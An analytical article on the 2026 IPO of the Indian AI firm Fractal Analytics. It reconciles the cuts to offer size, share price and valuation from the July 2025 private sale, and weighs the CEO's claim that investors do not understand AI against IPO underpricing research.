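# The Fractal Analytics IPO: Its Lower Valuation and the Claim That Indian Investors Do Not Understand AI

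## Fractal Analytics and how shares are first sold in India

Fractal Analytics is a Mumbai company that builds data-analysis and artificial-intelligence systems for large businesses. In February 2026 it held its initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of a company's shares to the public, at ₹900 a share. That price valued the company at ₹144.5 billion, or $1.59 billion, according to Reuters in *India: Fractal Analytics's $314m IPO fully sold on final day of bidding* (2026). Seven months earlier, private investors had bought shares at a price that valued it at about $2.4 billion. Srikanth Velamakanni, the co-founder and chief executive, told the newspaper Mint that the Indian market still needed educating about AI (Bhattacharya and Shah, 2026, *AI story not well understood in Indian mkt*). That may not explain the lower valuation. Investors may have understood the business and thought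 it expensive, or become nervous during a bad month for software shares. The private valuation may also have been too high.

### The company and its backers

Junior VC's *Can 25,000 Cr Fractal Take Enterprise AI from India Globally?* (2025), a blog post on the company's history, describes how five classmates from the Indian Institute of Management in Ahmedabad each put in ₹200,000 and rented a one-bedroom flat to start Fractal as a consumer internet business in 2001. According to the company's own documents, however, it was incorporated on 28 March 2000, as Fractal Communications. It took its present name in 2004. Two of the five, Velamakanni and Pranay Agrawal, still sit on the board and are among its "promoters", the term in Indian securities law for the people who founded or control a company.

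Fractal's customers today are big corporations. Fractal Analytics' *In the Nature of Abridged Prospectus* (2026), the summary that accompanies the application form, divides the business into two segments. Fractal.ai sells AI services together with AI products, most of which run on a platform called Cogentiq. The platform is a set of ready-made software agents (programs that carry out tasks with some independence), tools and connectors to a client's other systems. Fractal Alpha holds smaller AI businesses that Fractal started or bought, which sell subscriptions or licences. Fractal.ai brought in ₹27.0 billion of the group's ₹27.7 billion in revenue in FY25, the Indian financial year that ended on 31 March 2025. Consumer goods makers and retailers were the largest group of clients, followed by technology, media and telecoms firms.

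Most of those clients are American. The United States accounted for 65.2% of Fractal's FY25 revenue and India for 8.4%, according to the share allotment notice the company published after the sale (Fractal Analytics, 2026). Few Indian investors, then, will have encountered Fractal's work as customers, which gives the chief executive's remark some initial plausibility.

News reports and advisers call Fractal India's first "pure-play" AI company to list, meaning that AI is its whole business rather than one department of a larger firm. A partner at White & Case, the law firm that advised the banks running the sale, used the phrase when announcing the deal. The label doesn't indicate whether Fractal earns its money by selling the same product many times, as a software vendor does, or by selling its staff's time, as a consultancy does. The summary prospectus reports services and products as one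 line. Fractal also told bidders that no listed company in India or elsewhere had a similar business model, which, if true, left investors with no obvious comparison for judging the price.

Three outside holders owned about 63% of the company before the offer. Quinag Bidco is an investment vehicle that, according to Entrepreneur, the private equity firm Apax Partners manages. TPG, an American private equity firm, put in $360 million in January 2022, a deal that TechCrunch's *Fractal Analytics' muted IPO debut signals persistent AI fears in India* credits with making Fractal the country's first AI "unicorn", a private company worth more than $1 billion. The third is the GLM Family Trust, which received its original shares as a gift. All three sold part of their holdings in the IPO, as did two individuals. The promoters sold nothing. The allotment notice gives these figures (the percentages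 follow from the 160.6 million shares that existed before the offer):

| Seller | Shares held before the offer | Part of the company | Shares sold | Average cost per share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPG Fett Holdings (TPG) | 43.3 million | 27.0% | 5.0 million | ₹642 |
| Quinag Bidco (Apax) | 31.7 million | 19.7% | 9.8 million | ₹173 |
| GLM Family Trust | 26.5 million | 16.5% | 5.0 million | none (gift) |
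| Satya Kumari Remala and Rao Venkateswara Remala | 0.5 million | 0.3% | 0.3 million | ₹2 |

Every seller still made a profit at ₹900 a share. Apax received about five times its average cost and TPG about 1.4 times. Both firms also had a say in running the company. Apax partner Rohan Haldea chaired the board, TPG had its own nominee on it, and the two firms jointly nominated another director.

### From draft prospectus to listing

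An Indian IPO starts when the company files a draft prospectus with the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), the market regulator. SEBI then checks that the draft meets the rules on disclosure and investor protection, according to *Understanding DRHP, RHP and Prospectus*, a guide from the National Institute of Securities Markets. It does not judge the price. Fractal's summary prospectus carries the standard warning that SEBI has neither recommended nor approved the shares and does not guarantee the document's accuracy.

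SEBI approves a draft by issuing "observations" on it. The company ordinarily has 12 months from that day to open the sale, according to a note on the rules by the law firm AZB & Partners (2022). Fractal filed its draft in August 2025, so its window could not have closed before August 2026. The deadline therefore did not force it to go ahead in February 2026.

While SEBI reviews the draft, the company and its banks visit large investors to find out what they would pay. EY's *IPO roadmap* places these "roadshows" alongside the regulator's review. The company then updates the draft and files it with the Registrar of Companies as a red herring prospectus, which investors are meant to use to make their decision. Invest India (2018), the government's investment agency, defines this document as complete except for the price or the number of shares. Fractal's summary states the rupee amounts on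 sale but leaves the numbers of shares blank.

The company then sets the price terms. The National Stock Exchange of India (NSE) explains that in a fixed-price offer the company names one price, while in a book-built issue it announces a range and investors bid within it, stating how many shares they want and at what price. Small bidders can instead bid "at cut-off", which means accepting whatever the final price is. Fractal's issue was book-built, with a band of ₹857 to ₹900 and a minimum bid of 16 shares, or ₹14,400 at the top price. Because the two ends of the band were only 5% apart, public bidding could move the price very little. Most of the drop from the private valuation must therefore have happened earlier, while the company and its banks were deciding where to set the band.

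One working day before the public can bid, the company can sell shares to anchor investors, which are institutions it chooses. Their names and the price they pay become known before anyone else commits money, so a strong list serves as a recommendation. In Fractal's offer, the anchor portion was 60% of the shares set aside for institutions. The rules reserved 40% of the anchor portion for Indian funds, with 33.33% for mutual funds and 6.67% for life insurers and pension funds.

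Bidding then stays open for three working days. Everyone except the anchors applies through a system that blocks the money in the bidder's bank account, and the bank transfers it only if the bidder receives shares. After bidding closes, the company sets the final price and settles the allotment with the stock exchange. If a class of bidders asks for more shares than are available to it, its members receive shares roughly in proportion to their bids, while any shares a class leaves unclaimed go to others. The shares reach investors' accounts over the following two days and begin trading on the third.

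### New shares, existing shares and the classes of bidder

An IPO can include two kinds of share sale. In a fresh issue, the company creates new shares and receives the money from selling them. In an offer for sale, existing holders sell their own shares and keep the proceeds. Fractal's IPO combined a fresh issue of 11.4 million shares, which raised ₹10.2 billion, with an offer for sale of 20.1 million shares, which raised ₹18.1 billion. Nearly two thirds of the money went to the sellers in the table above.

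Fractal set aside ₹3.6 billion of its part of the IPO proceeds for research, development and marketing at Fractal Alpha, and ₹2.6 billion to pay down the debts of its American subsidiary. Another ₹1.8 billion was for new offices and laptops, and the rest was for acquisitions and general purposes.

Indian rules also divide an offer among classes of bidder. The division applies to the "net offer", what remains after shares reserved for employees, who in this case paid ₹85 less than everyone else. Fractal's notice gives the reservations:

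| Class | Who belongs to it | Part of the net offer | Shares reserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutional | Funds, banks, insurers | At least 75% | 23.1 million, of which 13.9 million for anchors |
| Non-institutional | Bidders for more than ₹200,000 | At most 15% | 4.6 million |
| Retail | Smaller individual bidders | At most 10% | 3.1 million |
| Employees | Eligible staff | Outside the net offer | 0.7 million |

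Within the non-institutional class, the rules reserved a third of the shares for bids of up to ₹1 million and two thirds for larger bids. Unclaimed shares in either group could go to the other.

Fractal was legally required to allot a large part of the offer to institutions. A SEBI board paper says that a company with a sufficient record of operating profit, tangible assets and net worth may sell its shares by either pricing method, but a company without one must use book building and allot at least 75% of the net offer to institutions. Fractal's prospectus says that the company did not meet one of the conditions. The likely reason is its losses before tax and exceptional items in FY23 and FY24.

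This rule matters for the chief executive's claim because the sale depended on institutions. Had they taken less than 75%, Fractal would have had to refund every bidder and abandon the sale. Small savers could affect how popular the offer looked, but their demand could not make up for a shortfall from institutions. If a failure to understand AI held the price down, it must have been mainly a failure by professional fund managers, some of them foreign.

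### Three measures of price

The price-to-earnings ratio (P/E), or earnings multiple, is the share price divided by yearly profit per share. If a company has 100 shares and makes a profit of ₹500 a year, it earns ₹5 a share. If it offers shares at ₹100, its P/E is 20, meaning a buyer pays ₹20 for each rupee of yearly profit.

If a company has 100 shares and sets an offer price of ₹100, its pre-money value is the existing shares times that price, or 100 × ₹100 = ₹10,000. If it then issues 25 new shares, it raises ₹2,500. Its post-money value includes the new shares and is 125 × ₹100 = ₹12,500, which equals the pre-money value plus the new cash. If an early backer also sells 30 existing shares, neither value changes, because the number of shares stays at 125 and the money goes to the backer.

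The new shares do change the P/E. The same ₹500 profit spread over 125 shares is ₹4 a share, so the P/E rises to 25. If profit then grows to ₹750, the P/E falls to about 17. Two analysts can therefore quote very different multiples for the same company at the same price, and both be correct, if they use different years' profits or share counts.

Fractal's valuation has the same ambiguity. Multiplying the 160.6 million existing shares by ₹900 gives ₹144.5 billion, so the figure Reuters reported is the pre-money value. Including the new shares, the value is ₹154.8 billion, which matches the "nearly Rs 15,500 crore" (a crore is ten million) in PTI's *Fractal Analytics Fixes ₹857-900 Price Band For ₹2,834 Crore IPO* (2026).

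Prices per share from before July 2025 also need to be adjusted for a bonus issue. That month, Fractal gave its shareholders free extra shares in proportion to what each already owned. A bonus issue lowers the value of each share without changing the value of the whole company. The costs per share in the table of sellers already include this adjustment.

### Timeline

- **July 2025:** Existing holders sell about $170 million of shares to other investors in a secondary sale, at a valuation of $2.4 billion.
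- **29 July 2025:** Fractal issues the bonus shares.
- **12 August 2025:** Date of the draft prospectus, as given by Goldman Sachs (2026), one of the four banks running the sale. The planned offer is ₹49 billion, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India's First AI Unicorn Fractal Analytics Files for $560 Million IPO*.
- **27 October 2025:** Bloomberg Law's *Fractal Analytics Said to Plan $555 Million India IPO Next Month* (2025) reports that the company has begun meeting investors and seeks a valuation of around $3 billion.
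- **23 January 2026:** Fractal converts its outstanding preference shares into ordinary shares.
- **2 February 2026:** Fractal files the red herring prospectus.
- **4 February 2026:** Fractal announces the price band of ₹857 to ₹900.
- **5 February 2026:** Mint publishes its interview with Velamakanni.
- **6 February 2026:** Anchor investors bid.
- **9 to 11 February 2026:** Public bidding.
- **12 February 2026:** Fractal allots the shares at ₹900.
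- **13 February 2026:** The two stock exchanges, BSE and NSE, approve the listing.
- **16 February 2026:** Trading begins.

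## What the offer documents show was cut

Press reports put the cut in the Fractal IPO at between 19% and more than 40%. The figures differ mainly because some measure the money the offer would raise, some the share price, and some the value of the whole company. The chief executive's remark about investors concerns price and value, and the cut of more than 40%, which was to the size of the offer, is weak evidence about either.

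### The size of the offer

In its draft prospectus of August 2025, Fractal planned an offer of ₹4,900 crore, or ₹49.0 billion. PL Capital's *TPG, Apax-Backed AI Company Fractal Analytics Files Rs 4,900-Crore IPO Papers* (2025) breaks that down into new and existing shares, which allows a comparison with the final terms:

| Part of the offer | Draft, August 2025 | Final, February 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
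| Fresh issue | ₹12.793 billion | ₹10.235 billion | −20.0% |
| Offer for sale | ₹36.207 billion | ₹18.104 billion | −50.0% |
| Total | ₹49.000 billion | ₹28.339 billion | −42.2% |

The fresh issue shrank by ₹2.558 billion, exactly the amount Fractal had said it might raise beforehand through a private placement of shares. If it had done so, it would have reduced the fresh issue to match. But the placement never happened, according to Fractal Analytics' *Price Band Advertisement* (2026), the notice that announced the price terms, so the company raised that much less.

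The round percentages probably come from SEBI's rules on changing a draft. A company that changes its fresh issue by more than 20%, or its offer for sale by more than 50%, has to refile the draft and go through another review. Both of Fractal's cuts are just within those limits. The company and its holders seem to have first decided to shrink the offer as far as they could without refiling, and then worked out the amounts. If so, the 42% doesn't measure how far demand had fallen short, and they might have cut further if the rules had allowed it.

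### The price of a share

The draft prospectus gave amounts in rupees but no price per share, so the IPO price has to be compared with what private buyers had recently paid. Fractal Analytics' *Basis for Offer Price* (2026), the part of the prospectus that justifies the price band, lists five transfers of existing shares between 14 and 25 July 2025, all at ₹5,550 a share. On 29 July, Fractal issued four bonus shares for each share held, so that price, divided across five shares, is equivalent to ₹1,110. The IPO price of ₹900 is 18.9% lower.

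The filings give ₹1,110 as the average cost of those five transfers, adjusted for the bonus. They list the bottom of the actual price band, ₹857, as 0.77 times that cost and the top, ₹900, as 0.81 times. Some reports call ₹1,110 an earlier price band that Fractal then lowered, but the filings contradict this.

The ₹1,110 benchmark comes from five transfers that totalled only ₹2.04 billion, about a seventh of the money that reportedly changed hands in the July sale. Fractal had to list only the last five deals involving its founders, the selling shareholders or holders with a right to nominate directors, so the filings don't show what buyers paid for the rest. Still, the price was the same on all five days, which suggests that the parties had negotiated one price for the whole sale.

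Fractal says that none of these holders bought or sold 5% or more of the company within any 30-day period in the 18 months before the prospectus, but newspapers reported that Apax sold about 6% in July. Apax may have spread its transfers over more than 30 days.

The same advertisement could also have made ₹900 look steep, because it puts the cap price at 10.84 times the average cost of shares acquired in the previous year. But that average, ₹83, counts the bonus shares as costing nothing. The highest purchase price in the calculation is ₹644, so the calculation must leave out the July buyers, who paid ₹1,110. Another comparison uses ₹304, the cost of preference shares that Fractal converted in January 2026 but that investors had paid for when the company first issued them. Of ₹83, ₹304 and ₹1,110, only the last is useful for judging what a willing buyer thought the company was worth shortly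 before the IPO.

It also allows a rough estimate of how much of the reduction in offer size came from the lower price. At ₹1,110, an offer of ₹49.0 billion would have meant selling about 44 million shares. Selling the same number at ₹900 would have raised ₹39.7 billion. The rest of the reduction, about ₹11.4 billion and more than half of the total, came from selling 31.5 million shares instead of 44 million.

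### The July valuation

Fractal's $2.44 billion valuation comes from the same sale. In the Legal 500, a directory of law firms, the buyers' lawyers, Saraf and Partners, say they acted for 22 investors who bought about 6% of Fractal from Apax for $150 million. Inc42's *Fractal Analytics Bags $170 Mn Via Secondary Sale At $2.4 Bn Valuation* names Trust Investment Advisors, Gaja Capital and Neo Asset Management as the three largest buyers. Some reports give the amount as $170 million or $172 million, but the reports agree on the valuation.

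The reports also disagree about where the money went. Venture Intelligence's *PE-VC Fund Investments*, a digest of deals, says Fractal raised funds for research and expansion. Rediff Money's *Fractal's Shareholders Raise USD 172 Mn Ahead of IPO* (2025) quotes a source saying that the sale was entirely secondary and that Fractal received nothing. The prospectus supports the second account. It would have had to disclose a new issue of that size, and the only large issue it lists for the period is the conversion of the preference shares.

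### Two values at one price

The share counts in the company's advertisement confirm that the two values reported at ₹900 a share, ₹144.5 billion and ₹154.8 billion, are the pre-money and post-money values. The advertisement lists 160,556,718 shares before the offer and up to 171,998,469 after it. HDFC Securities' *Fractal Analytics Limited*, a broker's note based on the prospectus, has matching share capital figures.

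Fractal issued 33,357 fewer shares than this maximum, which assumed that employees would buy every share reserved for them at their discounted price of ₹815. They bought about half, so the company needed fewer new shares to raise the same sum. It had 171,965,112 shares in total after the offer, and its value still rounds to ₹154.8 billion.

### Why the fall looks larger than 19%

The valuation fell 35%, from $2.44 billion to $1.59 billion, nearly twice the percentage fall in the share price. Most of the additional fall comes from a difference in the number of shares counted.

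Venture Intelligence converts the July valuation to ₹20,978 crore (₹209.8 billion). At ₹1,110 a share, that implies about 189 million shares, but Fractal had only 160.6 million when it went public. The July valuation was "fully diluted", so it included shares the company might have to issue later, chiefly to employees with stock options. Employees could already exercise options on 9.3 million shares, which brings the total to 169.8 million. Options they could not yet exercise probably account for most of the remaining 19 million, though the offer documents don't reconcile the two counts.

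Rediff Money's report calls the $2.4 billion an "enterprise value", but that can't explain much of the gap. Enterprise value is the value of a company's shares plus its debt, minus its cash, so it exceeds the value of the shares only if the company owes more than it holds in cash. Fractal would have needed net debt of about ₹21 billion to account for the gap, and it planned to spend only ₹2.6 billion of the IPO money on repaying debt.

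The exchange rate accounts for the rest. The July figures imply about ₹86 to the dollar, and Reuters' figures for February imply about ₹91. Changing one item at a time gives the whole route from one valuation to the other:

| Step | Shares counted | Price | Rupees per dollar | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 valuation | 189.0 million | ₹1,110 | 86.0 | $2.44 billion |
| Lower the share price | 189.0 million | ₹900 | 86.0 | $1.98 billion |
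| Count only existing shares | 160.6 million | ₹900 | 86.0 | $1.68 billion |
| Use the February exchange rate | 160.6 million | ₹900 | 90.9 | $1.59 billion |

Only the first change means investors paid less for the same thing. The change in share count, worth about $300 million, is a difference in method, and nobody lost money from it. The weaker rupee did matter to foreign holders. In dollars, an investor who bought in July paid about $12.91 a share, adjusted for the bonus, and the company went public at $9.90, which was 23% lower.

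Mint reported a discount of 26%, which matches the fall from the July valuation of ₹209.8 billion to the value after the offer, ₹154.8 billion. Comparing the two in rupees avoids the exchange-rate problem, but the later value includes ₹10.2 billion of new cash and the share counts still differ. Using the value before the offer, the fall in rupees is 31%. The best figure for judging whether investors marked Fractal down is 19%, because it compares the price per share in the same currency.

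Before the sale, press reports had suggested a still higher valuation. Priyamvada C (2025), in *Fractal Analytics to file draft papers for $500 million IPO*, cited two people familiar with the plan who expected the listing to value Fractal at more than $3 billion. Inc42 also had a source for $3 billion, and Bloomberg was still reporting a target of about that much in October. The $1.59 billion valuation is 47% below $3 billion, but nobody had bought shares at a price that implied the higher figure, and Fractal's filings never mention it. In its advertisement, the company told investors not to rely on media articles about its valuation, since neither it nor its banks had endorsed them.

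### The earnings multiple after the cut

Even at the lower price, Fractal was expensive relative to its profits. The advertisement gives a price-to-earnings ratio of 67.37 at the cap price of ₹900, compared with 22.35 for the Nifty 50, an index of 50 large Indian companies. Fractal's ratio uses diluted earnings of ₹13.36 a share for FY25, which spread the year's profit over existing shares and those that options could create. The July buyers had paid 83 times the same earnings.

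Other choices of profit and share count give multiples from about 45 to 110, all at a price of ₹900:

| What the calculation divides | Multiple |
|---|---|
| Value after the offer, by FY25 profit with staff share costs and some other items removed (₹3.48 billion) | 45 |
| Share price, by FY25 earnings on existing shares only (₹14.49) | 62 |
| Share price, by FY25 diluted earnings (₹13.36) | 67 |
| Value after the offer, by FY25 profit (₹2.21 billion) | 70 |
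| Value before the offer, by SBICAP Securities' figure for FY25 profit (₹1.96 billion) | 74 |
| Share price, by actual FY26 diluted earnings (₹10.97) | 82 |
| Share price, by twice the diluted earnings for the first half of FY26 (₹8.18) | 110 |

The multiple of 74 comes from the broker SBICAP Securities (2026), whose profit figure is lower than the company's own. SBICAP also shows a loss for FY23, when Fractal reported a loss before exceptional items and tax but an overall profit of ₹1.9 billion. SBICAP probably excluded one-off gains.

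The highest figure, about 109 times, needs the most caution. Sushil Finance, another broker, calculated it by doubling the profit for April to September 2025 to estimate a full year. Using more recent profit is reasonable, since buyers are paying for future profits and FY25 was nearly a year old. But Fractal earned only a third of its FY25 profit in the first half of that year, so doubling that half would have given ₹1.46 billion, compared with the ₹2.21 billion it actually earned.

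Earnings were split more evenly between the two halves of FY26, but doubling the first half still gave too low an estimate. Diluted earnings for the full year were ₹10.97 a share, according to Fractal Analytics' *Disclosure under Regulation 14 of SEBI* (2026), so IPO buyers had paid 82 times earnings for the year then in progress. They couldn't have known that in February, but the result suggests that the official multiple of 67 made the shares look too cheap and the brokers' 110 made them look too expensive. Whether any of these multiples was justified depends on how fast one expected Fractal to grow, and the analysts disagreed about that.

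The multiples bear on the chief executive's claim, because investors who saw nothing special in an AI company would presumably not pay three times the index's multiple for it. Investors in the IPO were paying for a good deal of growth, though less growth than the July buyers had paid for.

### Who bore the lower price

The offer for sale halved, but the sellers did not share the cut equally:

| Seller | Planned sale | Actual sale | Change | Part of its holding sold |
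|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPG | ₹20.0 billion | ₹4.5 billion | −77% | 12% |
| Apax | ₹14.6 billion | ₹8.8 billion | −40% | 31% |
| GLM Family Trust | ₹1.3 billion | ₹4.5 billion | +249% | 19% |
| The two Remalas | ₹0.3 billion | ₹0.3 billion | none | 62% |

TPG had planned to be the largest seller, and its decision to sell less accounts for most of the reduction. At ₹900 a share, its original plan would have meant selling about 22 million shares, half of what it owned, but it sold 5 million.

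The documents give no reason for the cut, but TPG's low dollar return may be one. Its shares had cost ₹642 each on average, so at the IPO price it was making 40% in rupees. It had invested $360 million in January 2022, and if that money bought its whole holding, the stake was now worth about $429 million, a gain of 19% in dollars over four years. That is poor for a private equity fund, and it gave TPG good reason to keep its shares and hope for a better price later. The banks may equally have asked the big investors to sell less, because new buyers tend to worry when insiders rush to sell.

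Apax had much less reason to wait. It had paid ₹173 a share and had already sold some shares in July at the higher price. If that sale was worth ₹14.6 billion and every share sold for ₹1,110, Apax sold about 13 million shares then. Including the 9.8 million shares it sold in the IPO, its average sale price was roughly ₹1,020.

The GLM Family Trust more than tripled its sale. It had received its original shares as a gift, so it would profit at any price, and it may have preferred cash now to holding out for a higher price. The increase partly filled the gap TPG left, but the total was still half of the original plan.

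The sellers received ₹210 less per share than they would have at ₹1,110. The difference was about ₹2.1 billion for Apax, ₹1.05 billion each for TPG and the GLM trust, and ₹70 million for the Remalas. These amounts are losses only if investors would have bought 20 million shares at ₹1,110 in February 2026, and there is no evidence that they would have.

The effect on the company was smaller. Fractal had fixed the amount it wanted to raise, so at the lower price it had to issue 11.4 million shares, when about 9.2 million would have been enough at ₹1,110. The new shares made up 6.6% of the company instead of 5.4%, which diluted existing shareholders more.

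The July buyers fared worst. They had paid ₹1,110 a share and sold nothing in the IPO, so they became public shareholders with a paper loss of 19%, or about ₹2.8 billion if they had all paid the same price. They were mostly Indian investment firms and funds, and seven months before the IPO they had been willing to pay more for Fractal than the IPO investors were. Their purchase weakens the claim that Indian investors did not understand AI, unless the claim applies only to those who buy listed shares.

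The founders sold no shares, so they too lost only on paper. Velamakanni held 8.8 million shares, which were worth about ₹1.8 billion less at ₹900 than at the July price. He therefore had a personal as well as a professional interest in the view that the market had undervalued his company.

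## The chief executive's explanation and the economics behind it

Velamakanni gave his explanation in two interviews in the week Fractal announced its price band. "Investors don't understand complexity. They don't like complexity," he told Bhattacharya and Shah for the article Mint published on 5 February 2026. He added that there was "a huge need to just educate the market on AI", because few AI stocks existed. The quotation refers only to investors, though Mint's headline applies it to the Indian market. The difference matters because Fractal depended partly on foreign institutions, and fund managers abroad had been able to study AI stocks for years.

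He also told Reuters that the company had received advice to "leave money on the table" because AI was a new category for investors. Reuters gave this as the reason for cutting the offer's size by over 40%. That is puzzling, because a seller leaves money on the table by charging too little, and selling fewer shares makes them scarcer, which if anything supports the price. Velamakanni may have discussed the price and the size together, in which case the advice probably concerned the price.

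Two articles on Whalesbook, an Indian market news site, give more detail. Kapoor's *Fractal Analytics IPO Priced Lower Amid GPU Woes* quotes the chief executive as saying that the advice came from "our bankers and top fund managers". Iyer's *Fractal IPO* adds that existing investors wanted to hold their shares for longer, which would explain why they sold fewer. These details need confirmation, because the site warns that some of its content may be AI-generated and contain errors, and both articles wrongly describe ₹1,110 as an earlier price band. If fund managers did advise a lower price, they had an interest in it, since funds like theirs would be buying the shares.

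Three months earlier, Velamakanni had presented listing first as an opportunity. Salecha reported for Reuters in November 2025 that Velamakanni hoped Fractal's debut would make it easier for other Indian AI firms to raise capital. That hope gave him a reason to accept a cautious price, because a failed first listing would have hurt those firms too.

### What he said after the listing

On the company's first results call after the IPO, on 6 March, Velamakanni said that investors expected a public company to widen its profit margins and that Fractal meant to do so, according to the transcript, Fractal Analytics' *Fractal Q3 FY2026 Earnings Conference Call* (2026). He did not complain about investors' understanding.

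The analysts on the call asked detailed questions. Manish Adukia of Goldman Sachs noted that Fractal kept about 47% of its revenue after direct costs, much more than India's listed services companies did. He asked why its operating margin was still lower than some of theirs. Velamakanni replied that Fractal counted research spending equal to 4.1% of revenue as an expense, while most of those firms did no AI research. Kawaljeet Saluja of Kotak Securities asked which underlying models Fractal's agents used, who paid to run them, and what happened when the errors of several agents compounded. Abhishek Shindadkar of InCred Capital asked whether the developers of the most advanced models might start competing with Fractal.

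Asking these questions required some understanding of AI. Velamakanni praised some of Saluja's questions and agreed that errors were one reason large companies had not yet adopted AI on a big scale. An investor who stayed away because AI agents made too many mistakes would have shared one of Velamakanni's concerns. But brokers' analysts advise investors and don't decide what a fund buys. Goldman Sachs and Kotak also belong to groups that helped run the sale, so their analysts were probably better informed than most.

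In later interviews he recalled being asked about profits before the IPO. In May, in *A Strong Q4 For Fractal Analytics* (2026), he said the CNBC-TV18 presenter interviewing him had repeatedly asked how the company could make money steadily. In July, in *Can Fractal Analytics Return To 30% Growth?* (2026), he told NDTV Profit that people had asked during the IPO whether margins would be consistent, and conceded that operating margins had gone "up and down a little bit". He made both remarks while announcing better margins, so they were partly a boast, but they also suggest that investors' doubts in February were about earnings at least as much as about AI.

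In the May interview, Velamakanni said that about 60% of Fractal's revenue came from "input-based" contracts, under which clients pay for staff time. Investors who treated Fractal as a services company in February and compared it with consultancies were therefore right about most of its revenue. Velamakanni wanted to reduce the input-based share to 40% or less within three years, because contracts that pay for finished work have margins five to seven percentage points higher.

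By June he was more optimistic about investors' judgement. In *Fractal Analytics FY27 Outlook* (2026), another CNBC-TV18 interview, he said there was "peak fear" about technology services stocks. Although a deliberate fall in profits is hard to explain to shareholders, he said the market would understand if companies accepted lower margins for a while to spend more on research. He was answering a question about whether Indian IT firms should go private, so this wasn't a direct retraction.

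He kept trying to educate investors. Ruchica S, in *Why Is Fractal's Founder Betting on Cheaper AI?* (2026), describes a letter to shareholders in which he compared falling AI costs to India's experience with cheap mobile data. He also compared the reorganisation that AI requires to the redesign of factories after electrification. Later in November, VCCircle's *Fractal in talks with up to 25 AI startups for acquisitions* (2026) carried a Reuters interview in which he said that a successful IPO by Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, would be a major help to AI companies, including Fractal.

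### How far to trust a seller's account

Velamakanni presumably heard many investors' objections himself, and he knew what his advisers had recommended. His account is therefore good evidence that investors found the company hard to assess, or at least told him so. It is much weaker evidence of why they would not pay more, because a fund manager who thinks a company is overpriced may find it more polite to tell the founder that the business is complicated.

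His February interviews also reached potential buyers, since he gave them a few days before bidding opened on 9 February. Telling bidders that the company had left money on the table amounted to telling them that the shares were cheap, and he would have had reason to say this whether or not it was true.

His explanation, as he stated it, is also hard to disprove. He could say that the company had sold its shares for too little if they rose after listing, and that investors still did not understand AI if they fell. Its parts have to be tested separately.

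### Three claims in one explanation

Velamakanni made three claims, each of which could be true without the others: that investors do not understand AI, that they lack listed companies to compare Fractal with, and that the company chose to sell at a discount.

Even an expert would struggle to value Fractal, because there are few companies to compare it with. Kotak Neo's *India's First AI IPO* (2026), a broker's guide, says Indian investors mostly have to look overseas for AI stocks, and names Alphabet, Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia. None of these is much like Fractal. On Fractal Analytics' March call, Velamakanni preferred to compare the company with Palantir, an American firm that also builds software on top of other firms' AI models. An investor could justify almost any price by choosing between Palantir and C3.ai, another American seller of AI to businesses. Iyer puts Palantir's price at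 about 343 times its yearly profit in February 2026, some five times Fractal's official multiple, and lists C3.ai as losing money and worth about $1.54 billion, close to Fractal's own valuation.

The claim that Fractal chose the discount partly conflicts with the claim that investors did not understand AI. If investors would not pay more than ₹900 because they did not understand AI, then ₹900 was the best price available and the company had no choice. If the company could have charged more, investors valued it more highly than the price suggests. Both claims can be true only if Fractal sold its shares for less than even investors who misunderstood AI would have paid.

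Press reports of Fractal's valuation before the sale suggest that the discount was at least partly forced. In October 2025, Bloomberg Law put the target at around $3 billion. Verma, in *Fractal AI Slashes IPO, Valuation in Question*, another Whalesbook article, reported that Fractal still wanted ₹180 billion after it had cut the size of the offer. That is about ₹1,121 per existing share, almost the same as the July price. If Verma is right, the company gave up on the July price only shortly before it announced the band, and seems to have done so because it learned what buyers would pay. It may still have set the price slightly lower than it had to, but only the later trading price can show that.

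### An example of money left on the table

Suppose a company's IPO sells 10 million shares at ₹200 each, and the shares end their first day of trading at ₹250. Investors were evidently willing to pay ₹50 more per share, so the sellers missed out on 10 million × ₹50 = ₹500 million. If 4 million of the shares were new, ₹200 million of that would have gone to the company and ₹300 million to the holders who sold the other 6 million.

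Now suppose private investors had paid ₹260 a share a few months earlier, and the shares closed at ₹190 on the first day. The IPO price of ₹200 was 23% below the private price, but the sellers left no money on the table. They received ₹10 a share more than the closing price, or ₹100 million more in total. Likewise, the fall from ₹1,110 to ₹900 cannot show that Fractal left money on the table.

American companies often do leave money behind. In *Why Don't Issuers Get Upset About Leaving Money on the Table in IPOs?*, Tim Loughran and Jay Ritter (2002) studied about 3,000 IPOs from 1990 to 1998. The sellers left behind an average of $9.1 million each, or more than $27 billion in total, about twice what they paid their investment banks in fees.

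Loughran and Ritter explain the sellers' calm with prospect theory, which holds that people judge an outcome by comparing it with what they expected. Suppose the founder in the example owns 30 million shares, sells none, and had expected a price of ₹160. When the shares close at ₹250, the founder is ₹2.7 billion richer than expected. The ₹500 million left on the table, which other sellers share, seems minor next to that. The theory implies that sellers accept underpricing most easily when they have just had good news. In the American data, shares rose about 32% on the first day when they were priced above the company's initial range, 11% when priced within it, and 4% when priced below it.

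Fractal's owners were getting about half the valuation they had reportedly hoped for, so the theory predicts that they would have minded giving up more. It also suggests that a company in this position sells its shares at only a small discount. The American percentages don't transfer directly to India, where companies set a narrow price band after sounding out investors. But they still make Velamakanni's account unusual, because he described a generous discount on a price that had already come down a long way.

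### Why sellers may need to offer a discount

Kevin Rock (1986) argued in *Why New Issues Are Underpriced* that sellers might have to underprice their shares because some investors know less than others. Suppose an uninformed investor bids ₹100 in each of two IPOs, one whose shares will rise by 20% and one whose shares will fall by 20%. Informed investors bid heavily for the first, so the uninformed investor receives only ₹25 of its shares and gains ₹5. Informed investors avoid the second, so the uninformed investor receives the full ₹100 and loses ₹20. The average return of the two IPOs is zero, but this investor has lost ₹15 on ₹125. Uninformed investors will therefore stop bidding unless sellers lower the price of all offers.

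A study of Singapore by Francis Koh and Terry Walter (1989) supports this. It used data on how many shares bidders of each size could expect to receive. New shares there rose by an average of 27% on the first day, but the average gain fell to about 1% after accounting for the poor chance of getting shares in the good offers.

Rock's model offers an economic basis for Velamakanni's claim, since investors who lack the expertise to judge AI companies would want a discount. But the model also assumes that some informed investors can tell good AI companies from bad ones. If nobody understood AI, no investor would have an advantage over the others for the discount to offset. Because Fractal depended on institutions, the uninformed investors it needed would have been generalist fund managers.

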